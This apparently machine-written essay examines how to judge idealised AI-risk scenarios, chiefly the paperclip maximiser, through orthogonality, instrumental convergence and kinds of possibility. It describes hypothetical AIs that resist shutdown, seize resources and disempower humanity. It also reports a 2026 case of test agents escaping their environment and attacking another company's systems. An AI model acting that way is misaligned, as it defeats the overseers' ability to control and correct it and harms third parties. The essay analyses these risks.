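# How to assess idealised scenarios in arguments about AI risk

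## What an idealised AI scenario is, and what there is to judge

An idealised scenario is an imagined case that simplifies or exaggerates features of the world in order to isolate one mechanism. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used such cases for more than twenty years, largely because the systems they were writing about did not exist yet. The best known is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses everything, including people, to make them. The case rests on several idealisations, which are individual assumptions, such as unlimited capability, that people know or suspect to be false of real systems. People still draw conclusions about real machines from it, and anyone who meets such an argument has to decide how far to trust those conclusions.

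### The paperclip story and its origins

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the paperclip story its usual form in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). In the first, he uses it to show how different an artificial mind could be from a human one. A superintelligence, by which he means an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have making paperclips as its only goal and would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, some pages later, the goal is the result of an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

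The story contains no malice, and nothing breaks down after the programmers' mistake. It also leaves out how the machine overcomes the people who would try to stop it. Bostrom fills that gap elsewhere in the paper by supposing that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and quite possibly without rivals. He warns that he has room only for a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, mentioned a machine devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a mailing-list message of March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. Who thought of it first is unclear, since Bostrom must have written the paper well before he presented it. It matters more that they drew different lessons from the story. In Bostrom's version, the programmers build in the wrong goal, which specialists call an outer alignment failure.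 According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose makers gave it some other goal and whose internal processes then settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Specialists call this an inner alignment failure. Not telling the machine to make paperclips would address at most the failure Bostrom described.

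The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used a more ordinary machine as his example, a chess-playing robot. In a March 2008 conference talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers took great care, a sufficiently powerful robot of this kind would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the paperclip example to a wide public and includes a version with a modest target. According to *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to the book, an agent that wants only ten paperclips still gains more by making it more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

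### The two theses behind the story

The story depends on two general claims, both of which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such an AI could be a superb planner and invent excellent instruments for surveying beaches, but these skills would give it no reason to adopt any other final goal.

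The thesis depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report an objection by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who hold that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that let it reflect on its own goals and revise them, and that such an AI would not keep a silly goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. This suggests that capable agents can keep bad goals, but those people had recognisably human goals, so it is weaker evidence that capable agents can keep arbitrary ones.

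Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining the argument to friends.

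The claim has exceptions. Bales and colleagues observe that money and influence are little help to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. They also cite Dmitri Gallow, who went through the proposed intermediate goals and found that some plausibly are convergent and others are not. Bostrom himself applies the claim only to "a wide range" of goals and situations.

In the paperclip story, the orthogonality thesis allows a highly intelligent machine to have a goal that takes no account of people, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to take what people need and stop them from interfering.

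### Why a false picture can still be useful

Scientists idealise all the time, for two different reasons. Often the full problem is too hard, so they solve an easier one and correct the answer afterwards. In other cases the full problem would obscure the one cause that interests them, so they leave out nearly everything else and don't intend to add it back.

The frictionless plane belongs to the first kind. A block sliding down a perfectly smooth slope at angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 degrees, that is 4.9 metres per second squared. With friction, the formula becomes g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.2, the block accelerates at about 3.2, so the frictionless figure is about 50% too high. If μ is above about 0.58, a block at rest does not move, and the frictionless answer is not even approximately right.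 An engineer can calculate this threshold from the same physics.

Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from around 1970, is an example of the second kind. Two types of household sit on a chessboard-like grid, and each household moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own type. Quite mild preferences are enough to sort the grid into solid blocks. Adding a correction term would not turn the model into an accurate description of Chicago, but Schelling's argument did not need one. The model shows that sharply divided neighbourhoods are not enough to infer strong prejudice, though people find that inference natural. Establishing whether the mechanism explains segregation in a particular city takes evidence about that city.

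The paperclip maximiser works reasonably well as a model of Schelling's kind. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom devised it to expose flaws in how people think about superintelligence, which they picture as a clever human. Used this way, the story counters the natural inferences that a harmless-sounding goal makes a harmless machine and that a clever enough machine would see that its goal was stupid. It does not have to resemble any real system to do this.

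The same story is harder to use as a prediction of how real systems will behave, because it lacks a correction term like the one for friction in the frictionless plane. Real systems have finite computing power, rivals, costs and people watching them. There is no accepted theory for working out whether such limits would slow an unlimited optimiser a little, as a μ of 0.2 slows the block, or stop it entirely. Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that agents without easy ways to gather resources may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and that the same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. He also writes that the strategic position of a superintelligence unsure whether it has rivals is something "we do not currently fully comprehend".

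Adding realistic limits to an idealised scenario may make the AI in it less dangerous or more so. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a commentary co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that competition over scarce resources can push even rational, human-like parties into dangerous behaviour. A rival might restrain a paperclip maximiser, but it might also give the maximiser a reason to attack early.

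A variant from Bostrom's 2012 paper is a simple example of the difficulty. An agent has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts out 99% sure and that successive checks raise this to 99.9%, 99.99%, 99.999% and so on. Each check adds less than the one before. But if checking has no downside and no other action has a higher expected value, one more check is always better than stopping, and the agent goes on gathering resources for checks without end. If each check also reduces the expected value by 0.01% of the value of success, the agent stops after two, because the third would add only 0.009%.

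So the agent in the example sought more without limit because the cost was zero. The calculation is easy because the example specifies the entire agent. For a real system, nobody knows what would correspond to the cost, how large it would be, or whether the system would weigh its actions this way at all.

### Three claims that people make with the same story

People use scenarios to make three kinds of claim, and they often confuse arguments by switching between them. A possibility claim is that something could happen. A tendency claim is that systems of a certain kind tend towards it. A forecast gives the probability that it will happen, usually by some date.

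The paperclip story needs little support if it claims only that a very capable machine with the single goal of making paperclips is possible. A coherent description of the machine provides most of that support, and the orthogonality thesis provides the rest. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to the claim that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, and explains that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *Arguing orthogonality published form* argues for the stronger claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible in our universe, but this is still a claim about what can exist.

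*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes a tendency claim. It defines the "drives" of AI systems as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Supporting this claim takes an argument that covers many designs and goals, which instrumental convergence is meant to provide, and preferably some observation of actual systems. Because of the "unless", the claim could be true even if the tendency is easy to suppress, in which case the catastrophe would not happen.

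Forecasting a scenario means estimating the probability that all its conditions will hold: that somebody builds such a machine, that it becomes powerful enough, and that the countermeasures fail. Evidence that the scenario is possible is little help in estimating that probability. Similarly, a chess player can prove that a strange position is legal by giving a sequence of moves that reaches it, but learns almost nothing from this about how often the position occurs in real games.

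Some classic arguments go directly from possibility to forecast. As AI Frontiers describes it, the usual method is to treat each AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, and to claim that few of those goals are compatible with human survival. Disaster would be likely if the draw were random, but developers do not choose goals at random. Bales and colleagues, taking up a point of Ben Goertzel's, note that human intentions, training material and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future systems, so what is true of possible goals in general may not be true of theirs. They add that anyone with strong reasons to think future goals will be arbitrary should state those reasons more clearly than people have so far.

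The forecasts in their survey also differ widely. Some pessimists regard extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2022 that an AI catastrophe by 2070 was more than 10% likely, and others doubt that the risk is even that high. All of them could accept that the paperclip story is possible and still disagree just as much about how likely a catastrophe is.

### What hangs on the reading

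People use scenarios like this one in arguments over regulation, research funding and the pace of development, and their conclusions vary with the scenario. Bostrom's 2003 paper recommends that humanity develop superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could help avert other dangers such as war with advanced nanotechnology. Others cite the paperclip scenario as a reason to slow down. The AI Frontiers commentary starts from a scenario in which humans and AIs compete for resources, and recommends giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts.

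Readers who dismiss the paperclip scenario risk dismissing instrumental convergence along with it. After Bostrom's book came out, several newspaper pieces tried to rebut it by pointing to the limits of the AI of the day, but the book was about later systems. In May 2025 the AI Frontiers commentary could fairly call language models poor examples of maximisers, because they had learned mostly by imitating people, though it warned that newer training methods might make their behaviour less human-like. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said the agents had done many things for broad instrumental reasons, such as trying to get better internet access because it might prove useful. That is very far from converting the Earth into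 paperclips, but instrumental convergence is the idea that best fits what she described.

Taking the story literally also causes problems. It draws attention to foolish instructions when the danger may lie in goals that nobody chose. It can also lead people to treat a mere possibility as nearly certain and forgo the benefits, such as the end of many diseases, that Bostrom lists in the same paper as the paperclip example.

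Such an argument is easiest to judge in a fixed order. The first step is to write the scenario out as premises. The paperclip case needs five, P1 to P5, which run from the building of a machine with one unbounded goal to the death or permanent disempowerment of humanity. The next steps are to identify what kind of possibility the argument establishes, relax its assumptions one at a time to see what changes, and consider the limits on what the imagined system could do. Analogies and formal models, including the theorems on power-seeking, then need testing before anyone relies on them. After that, the reader can look at how existing AI systems behave and what experts and forecasters think. The last step is to estimate a probability or decline to give one.

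## Writing the scenario out as an argument

The philosopher of science John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument told as a story. On his view, the details make the story vivid, but only the argument's premises and inferences can support its conclusion. If he is right, a reader can replace the paperclip story with a list of premises without losing any evidence.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler objects to this view with Galileo's thought experiment about tying a light stone to a heavy one and dropping the pair. Anyone who believed that heavier bodies fall faster had to say that the light stone would slow the heavy one, and also that the pair, being heavier, would fall faster than either stone alone. A stubborn opponent could avoid this contradiction by denying that two tied stones make one body with one weight. Nobody who pictures the stones takes that denial seriously, so Gendler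 concludes that picturing them contributes something that the written premises don't. Norton can answer that whatever rules out the denial is another premise, which should be written down with the rest.

Writing the paperclip scenario out as an argument loses less than doing the same for falling stones, because people have spent a lifetime watching things fall and nobody has seen a superintelligence. A strong feeling about how one would behave must come from somewhere else, such as films or dealings with other people, and it deserves little trust until someone has put it into words.

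### From the story to five premises

Starting with the conclusion helps, because the conclusion determines which premises the argument needs. "AI could destroy us" leaves open which systems, by when, and what "destroy" means. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find that people on both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" for extinction, while Toby Ord's wider definition also includes permanent collapse and irreversible dystopia. A good argument for one of these outcomes may only weakly support another.

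A definite version of the paperclip conclusion would be that by 2100 an AI system maximising a single quantity will have killed or permanently disempowered humanity. Bostrom did not make this forecast and gave no date, so anyone who uses his story as a forecast has to supply the date.

We can find the premises by working backwards from the deaths in the story. People die because the machine takes what they need or removes them as obstacles. For that to happen, somebody must have built the machine, and it must be able to overcome people. Overcoming them must produce more paperclips than leaving them alone, and the machine must not care about people enough to hold back. Put in order, these requirements give five premises.

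| Premise | Kind of claim | Support in Bostrom's story |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Someone builds a system that maximises one quantity with no stopping point. | Forecast, plus a definition of "maximises" | Assumed, by way of the programmers' mistake |
| P2: That quantity leaves out human survival. | Forecast about the system's goal | Assumed; the orthogonality thesis makes it possible |
| P3: Gaining resources and resisting interruption serve the quantity by more than they cost. | Claim about cause and effect | Argued for, through instrumental convergence, but with no estimate of the costs |
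| P4: The system is capable enough to do both against opposition. | Forecast | Assumed, by supposing a very powerful machine that may have no rivals |
| P5: Pursuit carried that far kills or permanently disempowers humanity. | Claim about cause and effect, plus a definition of "disempowers" | Follows almost at once if the machine uses up the Earth |

Bostrom gives reasons for P3, and P5 needs few. He stipulates P1 and P4, but a forecaster would have to spend most of their effort on those two premises.

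P2 is easy to overlook, but if the quantity included human survival, every death would count as a cost, and P3 would fail before the machine became deadly. Even under P2, a machine that needed human workers or trading partners would have a reason to keep people alive, and losing them belongs among the costs in P3. A stronger claim related to P5, called Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, is that almost any goal pursued to the extreme leads to human extinction.

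None of the premises P1 to P5 is a value judgement. The argument needs value judgements only when somebody adds "so we should slow down", which requires that the outcome would be bad and that slowing down would do more good than harm. Almost nobody states the first requirement, that extinction would be bad. The second is a separate dispute, partly about facts, and P1 to P5 don't settle it. Optimists can also use the list, because each way a premise could be false is a way humanity could survive. "AI Survival Stories" builds its taxonomy on this idea.

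Critics' arguments also benefit from being written out this way. Swoboda and colleagues do this for the popular complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk has certain effects, including more hype, more investment and more influence for technology executives. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. Writing out the complaint makes it clear that it needs evidence that the talk causes the hype. Swoboda and colleagues find none, and they suggest that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry about existential risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check whether the evidence is missing without trusting them.

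### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Each key word also has to keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If a word changes meaning between premises, the premises can all be true without the conclusion following. Philosophers call this equivocation. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument for AI risk makes this mistake. They reduce the argument to two premises, which together are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The first, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

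Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they read "intelligence" differently in each. In the singularity claim, a superintelligent system greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest, which they call general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" has Bostrom's narrow sense of fitting means to ends, which they call instrumental intelligence. So the thesis that a system could have any goal is about a different kind of system from the one that escapes human control in the singularity claim.

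Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, an intelligent system should be able to revise its goals on ethical grounds, as people sometimes do, and the orthogonality thesis loses its support. Suppose instead that it means instrumental intelligence. Programs with superhuman skill at Go already exist and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous one would have to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they call the line between such thoughts arbitrary.

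Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "reduces pleasure or adds suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still have no reason to care.

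Häggström also argues that such a machine would usually keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge both goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips. He allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap if it does. The maximiser would then switch, because switching would leave more paperclips.

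This reply fails if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold but does not rule it out, and he admits that his own case is somewhat circular because it presupposes that stable final goals are possible. Even if all three conditions held, they would not guarantee safety. Bostrom's 2014 book considers a superintelligence acting on the theory that only pleasure matters, which would have reason to turn human brains into matter that yields more pleasure. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, goes further than Häggström, arguing that even moral realism combined with internalism, roughly the view that moral judgements motivate, does not show that a superintelligence must have good goals.

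A simpler fix is to stop using the word "intelligence". Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability", meaning great skill at tasks that help in gaining power, such as developing weapons or making money on the stock market. None of P1 to P5 mentions intelligence, and P4 requires capability instead.

The repair removes the equivocation but leaves open whether a system able to defeat human opposition would still be maximising the same quantity by the time it did so. The argument works only if it would, so P1 has to mean that the system maximises the quantity and continues to do so.

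An exchange that Häggström recounts shows how easy this is to miss. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it gave up paperclips for that reason, maximising them had never really been its goal. On that definition, a maximiser can't be persuaded to drop its goal, but P1 also becomes harder to satisfy, because developers would have to build something whose goal stays the same as its abilities grow. People often give machines simple targets, but that is then much weaker evidence for P1.

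Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they say they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### What people leave unstated

People are more likely to leave out some premises than others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models worked on each task separately, and a third merged their results. The models sorted premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements, and tried to fill in any that a speaker had left out.

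Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left less than 10% of their factual claims and forecasts unstated, compared with about 32% of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value judgements, so those last three are the kinds of missing premise to look for first.

The models also paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a failure would leave no second chance. In the paperclip argument, they would disagree mainly about P4.

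These figures describe the guests of one podcast. The models filled in missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, which may make some people's reasoning look tidier than it was. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is good evidence that the extraction was faithful. The speakers might still reject premises that the models attributed to them.

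In *AI going rogue?*, a review published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2026, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil looked for unstated assumptions in academic papers. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers combining AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". The search returned 188 records after duplicates were removed. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 papers. Their coding sheet drew on questions about how a paper defines AI and risk, how it handles time and probability, and which material and social conditions it discusses.

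Many of the reviewed papers measure AI against human beings and infer general ability from games and benchmarks. A considerable share tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy without explaining how software would acquire them. Estimates of dates and probabilities are common. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. One exception is by David Thorstad, who argues that limits on hardware and research productivity make runaway growth doubtful.

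Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into a checklist. Among its questions are:

- Does the author justify claims of progress by results in closed-world games and benchmarks?
- Does the subject change from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and by what criteria does one become the other?
- Does the author expect capabilities to grow linearly, exponentially or in some contingent way?
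- Does the argument take account of economic, material and political conditions?
- Do the authors or their organisations have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

The checklist's questions about consciousness don't weaken the paperclip case, because P1 to P5 don't mention consciousness and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves it open. The question about material conditions is much more damaging, because P4 requires the machine to obtain chips, electricity and factories while people are trying to stop it, and the story does not describe how it would do so. The authors' interests may be a reason to check a premise more carefully, but they can't make it false.

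Bareis and colleagues' review covers only these two databases, so it excludes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and most of the other books, preprints and forum posts in which people developed the arguments. A journal article may not discuss an assumption that a book it cites defends at length. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases don't cover every view, and think that many critics publish elsewhere. They also report most findings in words such as "many" and "almost no" rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how common each assumption is.

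They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because an author's failure to support a premise does not show that the premise is false.

### Defending one claim and using another

Even with the premises written out, people can defend a weak version of a premise and then use a strong version. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about orthogonality. It calls the weak claim, that intelligence and bad goals could in theory go together, the "motte", meaning the easily defended position people retreat to when challenged. The strong claim they want to make is about how likely hostile AI is. In the paperclip argument, people make this switch when they cite the orthogonality thesis as evidence that P2 will be true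 of a system somebody builds.

The orthogonality thesis is ambiguous even as a claim about possibility. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes two versions. The weak version is that for almost any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible, and the strong version is that they are compatible in every environment. The AI that threatens to destroy all the paperclips is a counterexample only to the strong version.

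The same switch can happen in P3. It is fairly easy to show that extra resources are useful for most goals, and much harder to show that taking them from humanity would be worth the trouble. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version as strong as the argument needs. Even with a convincing defence, the argument would need further premises to get from power-seeking to catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts two significant ones, including the orthogonality thesis.

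A related mistake is to start with an "if" and later treat it as a "when". Bareis and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who warned of a "radical foreshortening of the conditional" in debates about the ethics of new technology. A writer says that a certain technology would have alarming consequences if it arrived, and a few pages later discusses how to deal with those consequences as though it were certain to arrive. With the paperclip maximiser, this happens when someone argues carefully that an unbounded and very powerful optimiser would be deadly, and then asks what should be done about the deadly optimiser that is coming. A reader can be 95% sure that P1 to P4 would lead to disaster and still think P1 unlikely. Preparing for an unlikely event can make sense when the stakes are high enough, but the case for doing so has to acknowledge that the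 event may not happen.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute a version of the argument that their opponents don't hold. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It argues that evolution shaped the two together, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. But Bostrom claimed only that a highly intelligent agent could in principle have a goal like making paperclips. The evolutionary argument may still count against P2 as a forecast, if training ties an AI's abilities to its values in a similar way, but it doesn't show that such an agent is impossible.

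Müller and Cannon are open to a similar complaint. They suggest that believers in AI risk could rescue the orthogonality thesis by becoming relativists, but would then have to say that nobody can even discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström, who is sceptical of objective moral truth but says he debates ethics almost daily, calls this a straw man. Müller and Cannon also treat it as certain, in their singularity claim, that superintelligent AI would be out of human control, but an argument for a risk needs only the premise that it might be.

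Rewording is hard to avoid, because few people set out their views as numbered premises. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments they reconstruct are plausible versions of a line of thought, and that no particular critic need endorse every step. A simple precaution is to put beside each premise a quotation from someone who holds it, and to compare the wording before attacking or relying on the premise.

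## Deciding whether the scenario has been shown to be possible

Once P1 to P5 are written down, most people will grant that each of them could be true, but "could" varies widely in strength. It may mean only that the speaker can imagine something, or that it conflicts with nothing anyone knows, or that somebody has shown how to bring it about. A perpetual motion machine is easy to imagine, but it conflicts with the laws of thermodynamics. A crewed landing on Mars conflicts with nothing we know, though nobody has managed one. We know that a crewed landing on the Moon is possible because people have done it.

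Defenders of AI risk arguments sometimes point out that superintelligence breaks no law of physics, but that is a low bar. Balázs Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that physical possibility, as philosophers usually understand it, is a special case of what John Norton calls logical possibility. Roughly, an event is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of physics, so it is physically possible for a fair coin to land heads a thousand times in a row.

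### What we can't rule out and what the world permits

A lorry driver comes to an old bridge with no posted weight limit. For all she knows, it will hold 40 tonnes. Philosophers call this an epistemic possibility. It depends on who is judging, since an engineer who has inspected the bridge may already know that it would collapse. Whether the bridge can hold 40 tonnes is a matter of objective possibility, which depends on its steel and stone, whatever anyone knows about them.

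If the bridge is too weak, what is epistemically possible for the driver is not objectively possible. An outcome can also be objectively possible without being epistemically possible. For example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war, but we know that it didn't.

"AI could kill everyone" can mean that nobody has proved otherwise, which is a claim about the limits of current knowledge. It can also mean that logic or physics allows AI to kill everyone. The orthogonality thesis is a claim of this second kind, about what logic allows or, in its stronger version, what physics allows. It is a mistake to infer the second kind of claim from the first, because not knowing what a machine can do doesn't show that it can do any particular thing.

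The philosopher Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, thinks we cannot judge what the world permits without relying on epistemic possibility. On his analysis, calling something objectively possible means saying both that it is consistent with what we know and that we know everything there is to know about it. Nobody is close to knowing that much about superintelligence, so any verdict on P1 to P5 reflects current knowledge and may change.

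### Betz's dilemma

When forecasters can't say what will happen or even give reliable probabilities, they can still try to say which outcomes are possible. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) asks how they could justify such "possibilistic" predictions.

He calls a possibility verified if somebody has shown that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, meaning what people currently know about the subject. Even then, the event may never happen. A possibility is refuted if somebody has shown that the hypothesis is false, given the same knowledge. It is open if people have stated the hypothesis but nobody has verified or refuted it.

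The dilemma arises when someone wants a single list of what is possible. Betz (2009), in *VARIETIES OF POSSIBILITY*, calls the two ways of drawing up this list modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. An inductivist lists only verified possibilities, and so misses real dangers. For example, in its 2001 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from climate models. Betz (2016) points out in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* that those models were already known to leave out a key cause, the melting of polar ice sheets. Nobody had ruled out a larger rise, but the range could easily make readers think otherwise. The IPCC later added upper bounds that did not come from the models alone.

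A falsificationist lists everything that nobody has refuted, and the list never ends. Joel Katzav, another philosopher of climate science, gives an example in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025). From what he knows about hacking, a six-year-old can't rule out that the child next door has hacked his offline Minecraft world, plays in it at night while the computer is off, and has greatly improved the graphics, although the world goes back to normal whenever the family looks. He can't rule out any number of similar stories either. Anyone who took them all seriously would have too many to consider and would spend time on things that can't happen. It is just as easy to invent stories about superintelligence. Nobody has refuted the story in which a machine turns the Earth into paperclips, or the one in which it leaves for another galaxy and never affects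 us again.

Betz proposes dropping the single list and reporting each possibility with its label. A coastal planner would then learn which rises in sea level scientists have verified as possible, which they have refuted, and which are open. Betz acknowledges that this creates a problem for standard decision rules, such as choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, because they assume that the possible outcomes are already settled. The planner would have to decide whether to count open possibilities, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of rule.

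Sorting hypotheses under these labels is also harder than it looks. Betz argues that a computer simulation verifies that its result is possible only if the model, its parameter values and its starting conditions are jointly consistent with current science. Most models include assumptions that their makers know to be false, so he doubts that climate, energy or economic models pass this test. Likewise, if the paperclip story needs unlimited capability to reach its ending, and we know that no machine has unlimited capability, then the story can't verify that the ending is possible, however coherent it is. Somebody would have to show that the ending still follows without that assumption.

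Refuting a claim that something is possible means ruling out every way it could happen, including ways nobody has thought of. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people worried that it would create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. The safety group replied that there was no consistent theory in which microscopic black holes were both stable and able to grow. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but finds a gap in this argument, because there might be such a theory that nobody has thought of yet. The group's other argument avoids this gap. It was that cosmic rays had been producing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years and the Earth was still here. Similarly, showing that a machine couldn't win by hacking, bribery or building weapons doesn't refute P4, because there may be other routes. To refute P4, a critic needs something that blocks every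 route, such as a physical limit.

### Grading worst cases

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019), who often criticises official climate assessments, developed Betz's scheme into a graded scale in a blog post on worst cases. Outcomes with strong support from both theory and evidence get 1, the top grade. Outcomes that experts generally agree are consistent with what is known get 0.5 to 0.8. Those that depend on a model simulation and on the plausibility of its inputs get 0.1 to 0.5. "Borderline impossible" outcomes, where even consistency with existing knowledge is in dispute, get less than 0.1. These grades are not probabilities, because an unlikely outcome can still score highly if nothing known rules it out.

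Curry then distinguishes three kinds of worst case. A "conceivable" one sets every input to its extreme and does not survive attempts to refute it, so she considers it of academic interest only. A "possible" one combines several extreme inputs and does survive. A "plausible" one contains at most one borderline impossible assumption. These categories are useful for checking how extreme an AI scenario's assumptions are. A paperclip maximiser with unlimited capability, a perfectly stable goal and no rivals would probably be a conceivable worst case. One that needed only a surprisingly stable goal might be a plausible one. Curry warns against simply counting extreme assumptions, since one may make little difference to the outcome and several may cancel out.

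Her boundaries between grades are illustrative, and one of her rules works poorly when applied to superintelligence. She classes an outcome as borderline impossible if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. Experts seriously disagree about most claims regarding superintelligence, so nearly all of those claims would count as borderline impossible before anyone had looked at the arguments. Calling them open would be more accurate.

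### Katzav's stricter notion and Dethier's objection

Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, wants the possibilities we act on to correspond to things that could really happen. On this account, a claim is epistemically possible if and only if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximately represents "the basic way things are" in its domain. That phrase refers to the circumstances in the domain and the laws or mechanisms at work there. Establishing the second condition requires showing that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring the event about. Showing this also gives grounds for calling the event a real possibility, which is an objective possibility that is still relevant to decisions.

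This test is stricter than asking whether anyone has ruled the claim out, because a claim can't pass merely because we know too little to reject it. It is easier to meet than Betz's test in one respect, since Katzav accepts approximate knowledge of the essentials, while Betz requires consistency with everything we know. One of Katzav's examples is the hypothesis that carbon dioxide emissions will delay the next ice age. Very simple models predicted a delay early on, but climate scientists treated it as an established possibility only after simplified three-dimensional climate models reproduced it.

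Katzav also recognises partial possibilities, which fall short of this standard. Some deserve no attention, some deserve research, and for others it is unclear whether anyone should act on them. Full possibilities, by contrast, are worth taking seriously in practice, even without a probability. For instance, after Britain left the European Union, a citizen of one member state living in another might have applied for local citizenship without estimating how likely further departures were.

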